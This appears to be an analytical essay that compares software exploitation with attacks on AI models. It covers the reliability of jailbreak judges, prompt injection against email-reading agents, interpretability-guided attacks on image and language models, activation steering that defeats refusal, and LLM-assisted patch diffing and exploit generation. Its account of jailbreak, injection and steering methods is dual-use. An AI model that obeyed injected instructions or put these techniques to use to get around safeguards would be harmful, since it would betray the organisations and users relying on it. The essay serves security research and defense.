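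Wang and colleagues did need a judge to decide which flaw each exploit used. For Mythos Preview's exploits, they used an AI judge, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. In 226 cases, Mythos Preview obtained the secret that proved it had run its own code, but in 69 of these it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. People also checked 58 exploits from various models, and the judge agreed with them on 56. A second judge, which the researchers did not use for Mythos Preview's results, agreed with them on all 58.

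### When another model is the judge

A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions doesn't crash, so someone has to read the response and decide whether it is harmful. Since researchers often test thousands of responses, they usually leave this to another language model, which is much less reliable at judging harm than AddressSanitizer is at detecting memory errors.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human verdicts on the same responses. One set contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, excluding plain refusals. People considered 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common test of jailbreaks, matched the human verdict 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successful were. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successes. It would have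 produced a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% based on the human verdicts.

That is fairly close, but only because the missed successes offset many of the false alarms. With a weaker attack, there are fewer successes to miss and more failures to misjudge. The JailbreakBench judge caught 75.3% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the failures. If the true success rate is *t*, the expected reported rate is

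0.753*t* + 0.117(1 − *t*).

The table compares this with JADES, the most accurate judge in the study, which divides each request into parts and scores the response on each. JADES caught 91.8% of the successes and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures as successes.

| True success rate | Reported with the JailbreakBench judge | Reported with JADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
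| 20% | 24.4% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 47.8% |

An attack that works 5% of the time would appear to the first judge to work about three times as often as it does. Error rates will differ for other models and attacks, and the responses in this set were unusually hard to judge.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse because researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any response. Suppose a model gives ten harmless responses to a request. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the JailbreakBench judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.883<sup>10</sup>, or 71%. With JADES it is still 33%.

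*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect with best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. By the usual measure, best-of-N was the most successful of the attacks compared. It dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

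The study is named for its finding that four judges did little better than chance overall. That probably exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because the researchers had people label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that almost any judge would get right. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful. Its percentages are reversed, but the counts fit its description of the scores. Mu found that a different version of StrongREJECT, using a newer model, agreed with people 93% of the time on the GPT-4o mini responses.

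Some judges err in the other direction. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the judge used in *AI Security Leaderboard* against 600 human-labeled examples and found a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%, so their results are more likely to understate how often strong attacks work.

### What counts as success

AddressSanitizer can detect a write outside a buffer without any information about the program's purpose, because no program is supposed to make one. A faulty login function breaks no such general rule. Carlini and colleagues note that their near-perfect way of confirming findings doesn't work when Mythos Preview reports a logic flaw of this kind. Nearly all failures of language models are like this. Developers publish rules for their models, but in ordinary language that leaves many cases open. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring,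 Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities can include such cases too, since its rules count anything the product's owner considers a vulnerability. That helps little with a jailbreak if the developer and the person who found it disagree about whether the response was harmful.

Responses can also be partly harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people scored each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 up as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count. Lee and Brumley's test does not count an exploit that fails in practice. It also grades exploits by stage, but a program can check whether an exploit has reached each stage.

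Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works 2% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Whether such a model is vulnerable therefore depends on how many times an attacker can try. Some software exploits are also unreliable, particularly those that depend on two events happening in the right order, but exploit developers generally try to remove the randomness. Lee and Brumley gave credit for a primitive only if it worked in all three rounds.

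Timm and colleagues, at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, deal with this by calling a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They built jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, testing 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. On Grok 4.5, they found that 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the guided ones were universal. They found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

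Turning a first success into a dependable jailbreak takes some work, and expertise helps. Timm and colleagues even call their techniques primitives. But an exploit developer uses one primitive to obtain the next, for example by using a leaked address to work out where to write. The techniques in a jailbreak mostly go into a single message, and none of them gives the attacker a new ability to build on. If the model complies, the attack is over, so the input that reveals the flaw is usually already the exploit.

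### Instructions and data

Many software attacks make a program treat data as instructions. A website vulnerable to SQL injection inserts what a visitor types, such as a name, into a command for its database. If the visitor types part of a command instead, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text only as a value.

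Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. An employer might ask a language model to assess job applications, and an applicant might hide a sentence in their application telling the model to approve it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database can handle commands and values separately, which lets programmers keep them apart. A language model receives the employer's request and the application as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

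Developers can train a model to prioritize some text, or they can mark which parts of the input are data. David C considers these measures useful but doubts that they will ever stop prompt injection completely, because the model itself does not enforce the distinction they add. Filters for known phrases are even weaker because an attacker can reword the message.

The argument explains why nobody has found a counterpart to the parameterized query, but it doesn't prove that nobody will. Even in ordinary software, separating instructions from data has not ended attacks. Modern processors can block data from running as code, so attackers instead run pieces of the program's existing code in a new order, as Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit did. Still, attackers must do extra work to get around the separation, and language models have no comparable barrier.

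### Attacks on agents

Attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, may again require a chain of steps. Suppose an attacker wants a document from a company whose agent reads incoming mail. The agent has to open the attacker's message, follow the instructions in it, find the document and send it. If each step works 80% of the time, the attack works only about 41% of the time. The company can also block individual steps, for example by requiring a person to approve outgoing attachments. David C notes that attackers will probably need several tries and that failed tool calls could expose them early.

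Success is also easier to check when the target is an agent, because a log records whether the document left the company. *SynChain* (2026), a study of multi-step attacks on agents that operate computers, used a language model to judge success from records of the agents' actions. The model's verdicts matched people's in 96 of 100 cases. The other four were false positives, so the model slightly overstated how often the attacks worked.

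But the attacker gains less at each step than an exploit developer does. A software exploit creates abilities the program was never supposed to provide, such as reading any address in memory. The agent in the example already has permission to read documents and send mail, so the attacker only has to influence how it uses them. The agent can even work out the steps itself, and *SynChain* studies attacks that induce agents to do so. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its own permissions. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

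The chain most resembles the one in software where the agent depends on ordinary programs to enforce permissions. David C favors a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. An agent reading a stranger's email then could not open the company's documents, however persuasive the email was. It also could not look up a document to answer a customer's legitimate question unless the customer already had access to it.

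## Attacks found by understanding a network's internals

An attacker who can already run a gradient search may gain little from studying what the network's neurons do. Studying them is worthwhile only if it leads to attacks the search would miss or makes attacks easier to find.

Exploit developers benefit from understanding a flaw. A fuzzer may produce one file that crashes a program, but someone who has read the faulty check `len > 16` knows that any negative length will get past it. An explanation of a network could be useful in the same way, by describing a whole class of inputs. In an interpretability-guided attack, the attacker uses such an explanation, and not just gradients, to choose the target or method. The clearest examples come from image recognition.

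### Baseballs and sharks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied Inception v1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. They ran a million photographs through it and recorded the activations at one random place in each. They placed similar activations close together on a map, divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce roughly those activations and calculated which answers the activations supported. The resulting map shows combinations of neurons that the network often uses, which are easier to understand than single neurons.

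Carter and colleagues found the attacks by comparing two similar classes, "grey whale" and "great white shark". One of the pictures that favored "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They concluded that the network was using one detector for both stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network classify the photograph as "great white shark", and it did. When they made the baseball larger, the classification changed to "baseball".

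Another comparison suggested that noodles shift the classification from "frying pan" toward "wok", but less strongly. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan also had less effect than the baseball. If the atlas can predict how well a patch will work, that supports the atlas more than one successful patch does. But this is a single case, and Carter and colleagues give the explanation after the result.

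Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images from the training data. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or about one in two when they could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the pictures weren't working just by covering the whale. They acknowledge that patches optimized with gradients are far more reliable, and warn that there is no such patch for some pairs of classes. They tested only one network.

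The baseball attack can work even if the explanation is wrong. Perhaps the detector has only one role, responding to a row of small marks on a pale or pink background, whatever the object. Under either explanation, a baseball would make "shark" more likely. The explanations differ on whether a pattern that resembles neither a baseball nor a shark would do the same, which the baseball's success can't show. Researchers have since disagreed about almost the same question for the cat-and-car neuron.

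### Written labels and CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI system trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character and to an image of the word "spider". This suggested that a word written on a picture could activate the neuron for its subject and change how CLIP classifies the picture.

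OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog therefore makes CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work on 1,000 images. They found some of the words by looking for neurons sensitive to text, and others by trying the names of the image classes to see which worked.

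| Intended answer | Text added to the image | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

Inspection produced both the most and the least successful of these four attacks. None of the three texts found by inspection is a class name, so a search limited to class names would have missed them. But a person could probably have guessed "trash" and "meow" without looking at any neurons. The dollar signs, which worked least often, are harder to guess.

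The idea for the attacks may also have come less from studying neurons than the paper's title suggests. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks when the researchers discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, which someone could discover from CLIP's answers alone.

The explanation is useful mainly because a person can remember it and apply it elsewhere. A patch optimized with gradients also works as a printed sticker, but someone has to compute it first. Once people know that CLIP responds to writing, they can attack it with pen and paper, without access to the weights, and Goh and colleagues say a six-year-old could do it.

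*SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs containing misleading text, shows that newer models that combine vision and language still have this weakness. Text added digitally was as effective as real writing in the scene, so researchers can test for the problem without photographing handwritten labels.

Studying individual neurons leaves much about CLIP unexplained. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighborhood. They found no San Francisco neuron, and the city's representation didn't seem to divide into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". Someone who studied only the readable neurons would have missed this ability and any flaw connected with it.

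A later study, *Dyslexify*, used an explanation of the same weakness to defend CLIP. Attention heads move information between places in the image, and the study located heads, all in the later half of the network, that pass written text on to the final answer. Switching off selected heads improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. This is a harder test of the explanation than an attack, because the explanation has to predict both which errors will disappear and which abilities will survive.

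### Attacks from descriptions of neurons

Inspecting neurons by eye is slow, so researchers have tried to produce descriptions automatically. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons by joining labels with "and", "or" and "not". It describes one neuron in a scene-recognition network as "(water or river) and not blue".

Mu and Andreas scored each description by marking the parts of each image where the neuron was most active and the parts where the description applied, then dividing the area with both marks by the area with at least one. Suppose the neuron is strongly active on 100 pixels, the description covers 100, and 18 pixels are in both. Together they cover 182 pixels, so the score is 18/182, or about 0.099. The average score was 0.099 when descriptions could use up to ten labels, and 0.059 when they could use only one.

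Although these scores are low, some of the descriptions were good enough to suggest attacks. The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas colored the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the answer changed to "grotto". The same change fooled several networks they hadn't inspected, which suggests a bias in the shared training data. Another neuron, which contributes to "clean room", also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the network answer "clean room". This didn't work on the other networks, so it was probably a quirk of the network they studied.

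They did the same with a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and favors "contradicts". In their example, the first sentence describes three women preparing a meal. "The ladies are cooking" follows from it. "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" does neither, since other people might be cooking too, but the network labeled it a contradiction.

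Mu and Andreas call such inputs "copy-paste" examples. They made the examples by hand and give no overall success rate, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often. The igloo worked fairly reliably in different sizes and positions, while a similar attack on street scenes was more sensitive to size and position.

In the network that compares sentences, the neurons with the best descriptions tended to be active when the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). A neuron that a few words can describe is probably following a crude rule, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Such neurons are a good place to look for flaws, but they are unrepresentative of the rest of the network. An attack based on a clear description may have succeeded because its author picked one of the few parts simple enough to describe. In the network that recognizes scenes,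 the correlation was weaker and positive (0.31).

The descriptions of the scene neurons also cover only a small part of each neuron's behavior, because Mu and Andreas used just the strongest 0.5% of its activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticize this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* and propose describing several ranges of activation separately. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a description as proof of what causes a network's answer, or a missing description as proof that the network doesn't represent something.

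### Finding the same attacks without an explanation

In all of these image studies, people had to interpret the network and try out ideas. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They used gradients to create artificial patches that caused a chosen mistake, then searched 265,457 natural images for ones that produced similar activations and tested the best candidates.

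The automated method's developers knew of nine successful copy-paste attacks on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Three of these came from Carter and colleagues. The method found working patches for all nine, in most cases with features similar to the ones people had found, and it also found features that earlier researchers had not reported. It uses the network's activations, but nobody has to know what any neuron represents before the search. People can then see from the results, for example, that cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons.

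They then ran the method on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses, keeping ten pictures for each pair. Of these 50,000 pictures, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time. For comparison, they pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the intended class itself, and 10.4% of those succeeded. A piece of a shark is therefore a reasonable first choice for someone who only wants the network to mistake a whale for a shark, but the surprising patches are more useful for learning about the network.

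Natural pictures were much less effective between unrelated classes. In a test with clothing and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 pictures caused the intended mistake at least half the time, although the artificial patches usually did. The attack that people could describe was therefore far weaker than the gradient search that produced it.

Testing interpretability tools directly requires flaws that researchers already know about. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such flaws in an image network by changing some of its training data. One made the network classify images with a smiley-face sticker as "bullfrog", and another made it classify images with a fork as "cicada". They used nine tools to generate pictures of what might trigger each mistake, then asked 1,000 people to choose the real trigger from eight options,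 where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

On average, no tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best tools came from research on adversarial attacks or built on it. Pictures of what neurons inside the network respond to were less helpful than pictures generated from the output alone. This may be because several neurons together represent a trigger, and many of the neurons that influence an answer have nothing to do with the trigger.

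The test has only 12 flaws, and its multiple-choice questions are easier than finding a trigger without any options to choose from. Networks also tend to learn planted flaws as unusually strong associations, so natural flaws may be harder to find. But the study is from 2023, before researchers had most of the tools they now use to study language models.

### Representations of refusal

Several studies of language models still use gradients to search for an input, but base the goal of the search on the model's internal representation of refusal. Earlier searches often aimed to make the model output an exact harmful sentence, which can be a poor goal because the model might comply in different words.

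In 2025, researchers reported that this approach succeeded 80–95% of the time on small open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. It took minutes or seconds, whereas in their tests existing techniques often failed or took hours. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that an explanation of a network's internals can make an attack much faster.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from understanding the network. The compared methods had unequal computing time, although here the guided search used less. They also had different goals, which is a more serious problem. To measure what the explanation of refusal contributes, researchers would need to change only the goal and keep the search method, the number of model runs and the judge the same. They should also try internal goals that nobody has interpreted. If those worked equally well, the benefit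 would come from having any goal inside the network, not from the explanation.

The figures also don't carry over to larger models or to hosted services with safeguards. A hosted model may have a separate filter, which is another network with its own activations, so an input that avoids the model's internal signs of refusal may still trigger the filter.

Refusal probably involves more than one mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* examines 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were highly accurate on the methods they were trained on but did poorly on other methods. Different jailbreaks evidently work through different features of the prompt. A probe could therefore explain one family of attacks well, and even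 help someone produce more of them, but miss another family almost entirely.

The same researchers made Gemma 7B comply more reliably than 34 of the 35 methods did by using probes to choose changes to its activations. But an attacker who changes activations is altering their own copy of the model.

*Breaking Bad*, a 2025 safety audit of eight open models, also used two methods to steer the activations in copies of the models. On a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, one method produced harmful responses to up to 91% of the test requests and the other to up to 83%. GPT-oss-120B resisted both. The smallest Qwen and Phi models mostly gave harmful responses less often than the larger ones.

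As with edited weights, these results don't show that prompts would succeed as often as steering. GPT-oss-120B might still be vulnerable to prompts in ways that steering did not reveal, and a small model that resists steering isn't necessarily safer in ordinary use.

### Explanations used for defense

Defenders can use the same kinds of explanation, and unlike outside attackers, they can change the network itself. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied networks that classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. They collected comments that had fooled each classifier after small changes in wording, then switched off its attention heads one at a time. In a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on these altered comments by 70.4 percentage points. In Llama Guard 2, a larger model that screens text for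 safety, the largest gain from switching off one head was 37.3 points.

The gain of 70.4 points is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have gained about 50. The researchers had selected comments that the classifier got wrong, so accuracy started near zero, and there are only two possible answers. Two other classifiers, trained on machine-written statements, gained only about 24 points from switching off their best head, less than random guessing would give.

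Guessing by coin flip would also ruin accuracy on ordinary comments, so a defense's effect on that accuracy matters as much as its gain against attacks. The paper's summary reports a loss of at most 0.6 points. But its detailed results show that switching off the head that produced the 70.4-point gain also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11.58 points, from 79.88% to 68.30%, because that classifier uses the same head to recognize toxic comments. The smaller figure is more plausible for the classifiers trained on machine-written statements, where the heads that the attack exploits are mostly different from those used to classify ordinary comments.

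Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared their method with retraining. On the Wikipedia comments, switching off heads did at least as well as training on attacks, but on the machine-written comments, retraining with additional examples did better. The gains from switching off heads apply to attacks made against the original classifier. An attacker with the altered weights could run the gradient search again.

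An explanation can also fail when defenders try to use it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) traced how features in Llama 2 7B influenced one another. In their main experiment, they paired 30 harmless prompts with 30 attempted jailbreaks, four of which succeeded. They expected attacks to suppress features connected with safety, but 23 of the 30 pairs showed no suppressed features, and the number suppressed was unrelated to whether the attack succeeded.

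Of the four measures, only the change in the strongest paths between features was clearly associated with success, with a correlation of 0.46. By chance alone, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 1% of the time for a single measure, and about 4% of the time for at least one of four independent measures. The result is suggestive, but it depends on only four successful attacks.

Wagle and colleagues then switched off the three most important features in each of the four successful attacks, and all four still worked. They conclude that the attacks work through many distributed paths, but their method may have picked the wrong features, or unusual prompts may both change the paths more and succeed more often. The experiment contradicts the paper's summary, which says that targeted interventions make the model more robust. The researchers' measure helped predict which attacks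 would work, but they did not find a way to use it to stop one.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from interpretability to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, a known defense in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it to resist. Generating the attacks can take about two thirds of that computation. The researchers generated them on a smaller copy of the model, with 25% of the neurons in certain layers removed, then used them to train the full model.

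To decide which neurons to keep, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the error with respect to that activation, then added up the absolute values over a set of examples. On one example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.05, because changing its activation would hardly affect the error.

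The smaller copy reduced the computation per training step by about 20%. Combining it with a more efficient way of updating the model brought the average saving to 29.6%, with what He and colleagues call a moderate loss of robustness. They tested only models that classify text, so the saving may be different for chatbots. They call the neurons they keep a circuit, but they chose them using activations and gradients, without having to work out what any of them represents.

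## What fixes reveal, and why models are hard to fix

When a developer fixes a vulnerability in a program, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find where the vulnerability was and what the fix prevents. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. Many people take days or weeks to install updates, and in the meantime attackers can target anyone who still runs the old version.

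Suppose a vendor repairs the textbook program by declaring `len` as unsigned. In the binary, the byte 7F in the length check becomes 77. This change only matters for negative lengths, so an analyst who spots it no longer has to search the program for flaws.

Real updates are messier. Recompiling a program moves code around, so analysts use a tool that matches functions in the old and new binaries and lists those that differ. Most of the differences are unrelated to security. The analyst has to find the security fix, infer the flaw it corrects and build an exploit.

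Defenders used to have some time after a fix was released before attackers exploited the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

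### Turning a patch into an exploit automatically

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a 2008 paper by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, showed that software could do much of this work in minutes. Programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs, so an input that fails the new check will probably break the old version.

In Brumley and colleagues' running example, a program adds 2 to an even input or 3 to an odd one, then requests that many bytes of memory. The numbers are 32-bit and wrap to zero after 4,294,967,295, so the three largest inputs produce a request for 0 or 2 bytes, far less than the program expects. Random guessing would find one of the three about once in 1.4 billion tries. The patch adds a check that the result is larger than the input. They reverse this condition and give it to a constraint solver, much as SAGE does, and only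 those three inputs satisfy it. They then run the unpatched program on the solver's answer to confirm that it fails.

They tried this on five Microsoft programs, using only the binaries, and got an exploit for each. This took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the comparison. Following the conditions along one recorded run was enough for three of the programs. For the other two, they also had to analyze the vulnerable function statically, because no input that followed the recorded path could fail the new check.

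The method only works when the fix is an added check. If the programmer makes the buffer larger instead, there is no condition to reverse. Errata Security also objected, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), that the paper's "exploits" were not working exploits and that it had automated only one of many steps. The objection about working exploits is fair for three of the five programs, which at first only crashed. Brumley and colleagues had to launch those attacks repeatedly before they gained control. But the other two attacks were usable as they stood. One read protected files on a web server, and the other froze the whole machine.

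Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement that Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the computers that checked for a patch. They suggest hiding the important change among many unimportant ones, or sending everyone an encrypted patch and releasing the short key later so that all computers can install the patch at the same time.

### Fixes that appear before the update

Open-source projects can give attackers an even earlier start, because a fix often appears in the public source code before users receive the update. Barth, Li and colleagues studied this in Firefox 3 in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011). Firefox's main code repository received about 39 changes a day, and fewer than one in 100 fixed a vulnerability, so people assumed that attackers would struggle to find the security fixes.

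But many changes cited the number of a bug report, and Mozilla restricted access to reports about vulnerabilities. Anyone who looked up the report and found it locked could tell that the change was probably a security fix. Checking for locked reports would have identified at least one unreleased fix on 260 of 300 days.

Mozilla began to obscure the descriptions of its security fixes, so Barth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on what remained, such as the author and size of each change. The author was the most useful clue, since members of Mozilla's security team wrote many of the fixes. Someone examining the classifier's top two suggestions each day would have known of an unreleased fix for an extra 148 days out of 229. Choosing two changes a day at random would have added 82 days. These figures cover only finding the fix, and the attacker would still have to exploit the flaw.

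Barth and colleagues concluded that Mozilla should keep security fixes in a private copy of the code until release. Fifteen years later, Xiao and colleagues found that the fixes they studied were still public for a median of 19 days before users got them. Mozilla has since moved from roughly monthly to weekly minor releases, which shortens the wait.

### Language models and patches

Bishop Fox's *LLM-Assisted Vulnerability Research* describes 2025 tests on the most tedious part of the work, finding the relevant change. The security firm decompiled the old and new binaries for four serious flaws and gave the changed functions to three Claude models. The models summarized each function, then ranked the functions by how well they fit the vendor's description of the flaw. The table combines the completed runs of all three models.

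| Flaw | Changed functions | Vulnerable function in top 5 | In top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | 27 | 30 of 30 runs | 30 of 30 |
| Outside text treated as formatting commands | 134 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Bypassed authorization | 1,424 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Buffer overflow | 708 | 0 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

Bishop Fox emphasizes that the vulnerable function ranked in the top 25 in 66% of runs. That measure is generous because the first update changed only 27 functions, two of them vulnerable, so almost any ranking of that update would have succeeded. The models put a vulnerable function in the top five in 59% of runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in every run for the authorization flaw. Each run cost about $36, but few people could have read all 1,424 functions quickly.

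The buffer overflow was hard to find because the vendor's description gave little detail and most of the changed functions had only gained stack canaries. The vendor had in effect hidden the fix among unimportant changes, as Brumley and colleagues had suggested doing on purpose. No model found the function until the testers told the models to ignore the canaries, and then only the smallest model found it.

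Newer models can also build the exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each to gain full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Its training data might have described some of the flaws, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

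Xiao and colleagues tested patches more directly by giving models the source-code change for Firefox and the old and new binaries for the Windows kernel. The Windows flaws dated from after the models' training data ended. The table shows how many patches the two best models turned into a crash and how many into a working exploit.

| Model | Firefox crashes (18 patches) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (21 patches) | Windows exploits |
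|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did about as well with binaries as with source code. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the Firefox exploits had to take over the browser's JavaScript engine and the Windows ones had to give an ordinary user full control. Microsoft also publishes a symbol table for its kernel, and a decompiler and a comparison tool had already processed the binaries. Still, an update narrows the search so much that lacking source code probably matters less here than when looking for an unknown flaw.

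The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, but users would have waited another 18 days for the update. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. One of Microsoft's automatic update services typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker would still have to find victims and get the exploit to them, which Xiao and colleagues did not test.

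### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The first step of patch diffing, matching the parts of the old version to the new, is easier on networks. If a developer trains a model further without changing its architecture, every weight in the new version has a counterpart in the old one, and anyone with both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other. But further training can shift weights throughout the network by small amounts, so there may be no changed function to read, and researchers have to work out what the shifts do together.

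*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six gave harmful advice, six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

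The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens. They averaged these differences over all the texts, which removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences for three texts are (5, 1), (5, −2) and (5, 1), the average is (5, 0), leaving only the constant shift. They translated this shift into tokens, and they also added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke, the model trained on false baking facts then wrote about baking cakes.

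To measure how much the activation differences reveal, researchers gave the results to an AI agent that could also put five questions to both versions of each model. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the differences also recovered enough specific details to score at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

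Minder and colleagues warn that these traces are probably much stronger than those of ordinary training. Each model's training documents all concerned one subject, so the model could improve its predictions by always leaning toward that subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. Training a model to be a general chatbot left few or no traces. A real update usually has many goals, so this method would reveal less about it.

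*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed training data. It compares the scores that the two versions of the model give to every possible next token and counts which tokens gain most often. The word "cake" may gain slightly even in a text about something else, without becoming likely enough for the model to write it. The method worked better than activation differences even when the training documents were mixed with twice as much unrelated text. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

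The weights alone can also be informative. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones and split each resulting table of changes, Δ*W*, into a sum:

Δ*W* = σ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each term responds to one pattern *v* in the incoming activations and pushes the output in one direction *u*, with strength σ. The strongest terms come first, so an analyst can study a few directions instead of millions of separate changes. In published models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, these directions pointed to training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check their findings against it.

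### What an old copy is worth

Someone who kept an old copy of an open model can use all of these methods on the new release. If the new version runs only on its developer's servers, they can usually compare just the replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that comparing replies revealed undocumented differences between preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini. But in another test, the comparison failed to reveal that a model had been trained to assume its user was female. It showed only that the model's replies had become shorter and worse, a side effect of the training.

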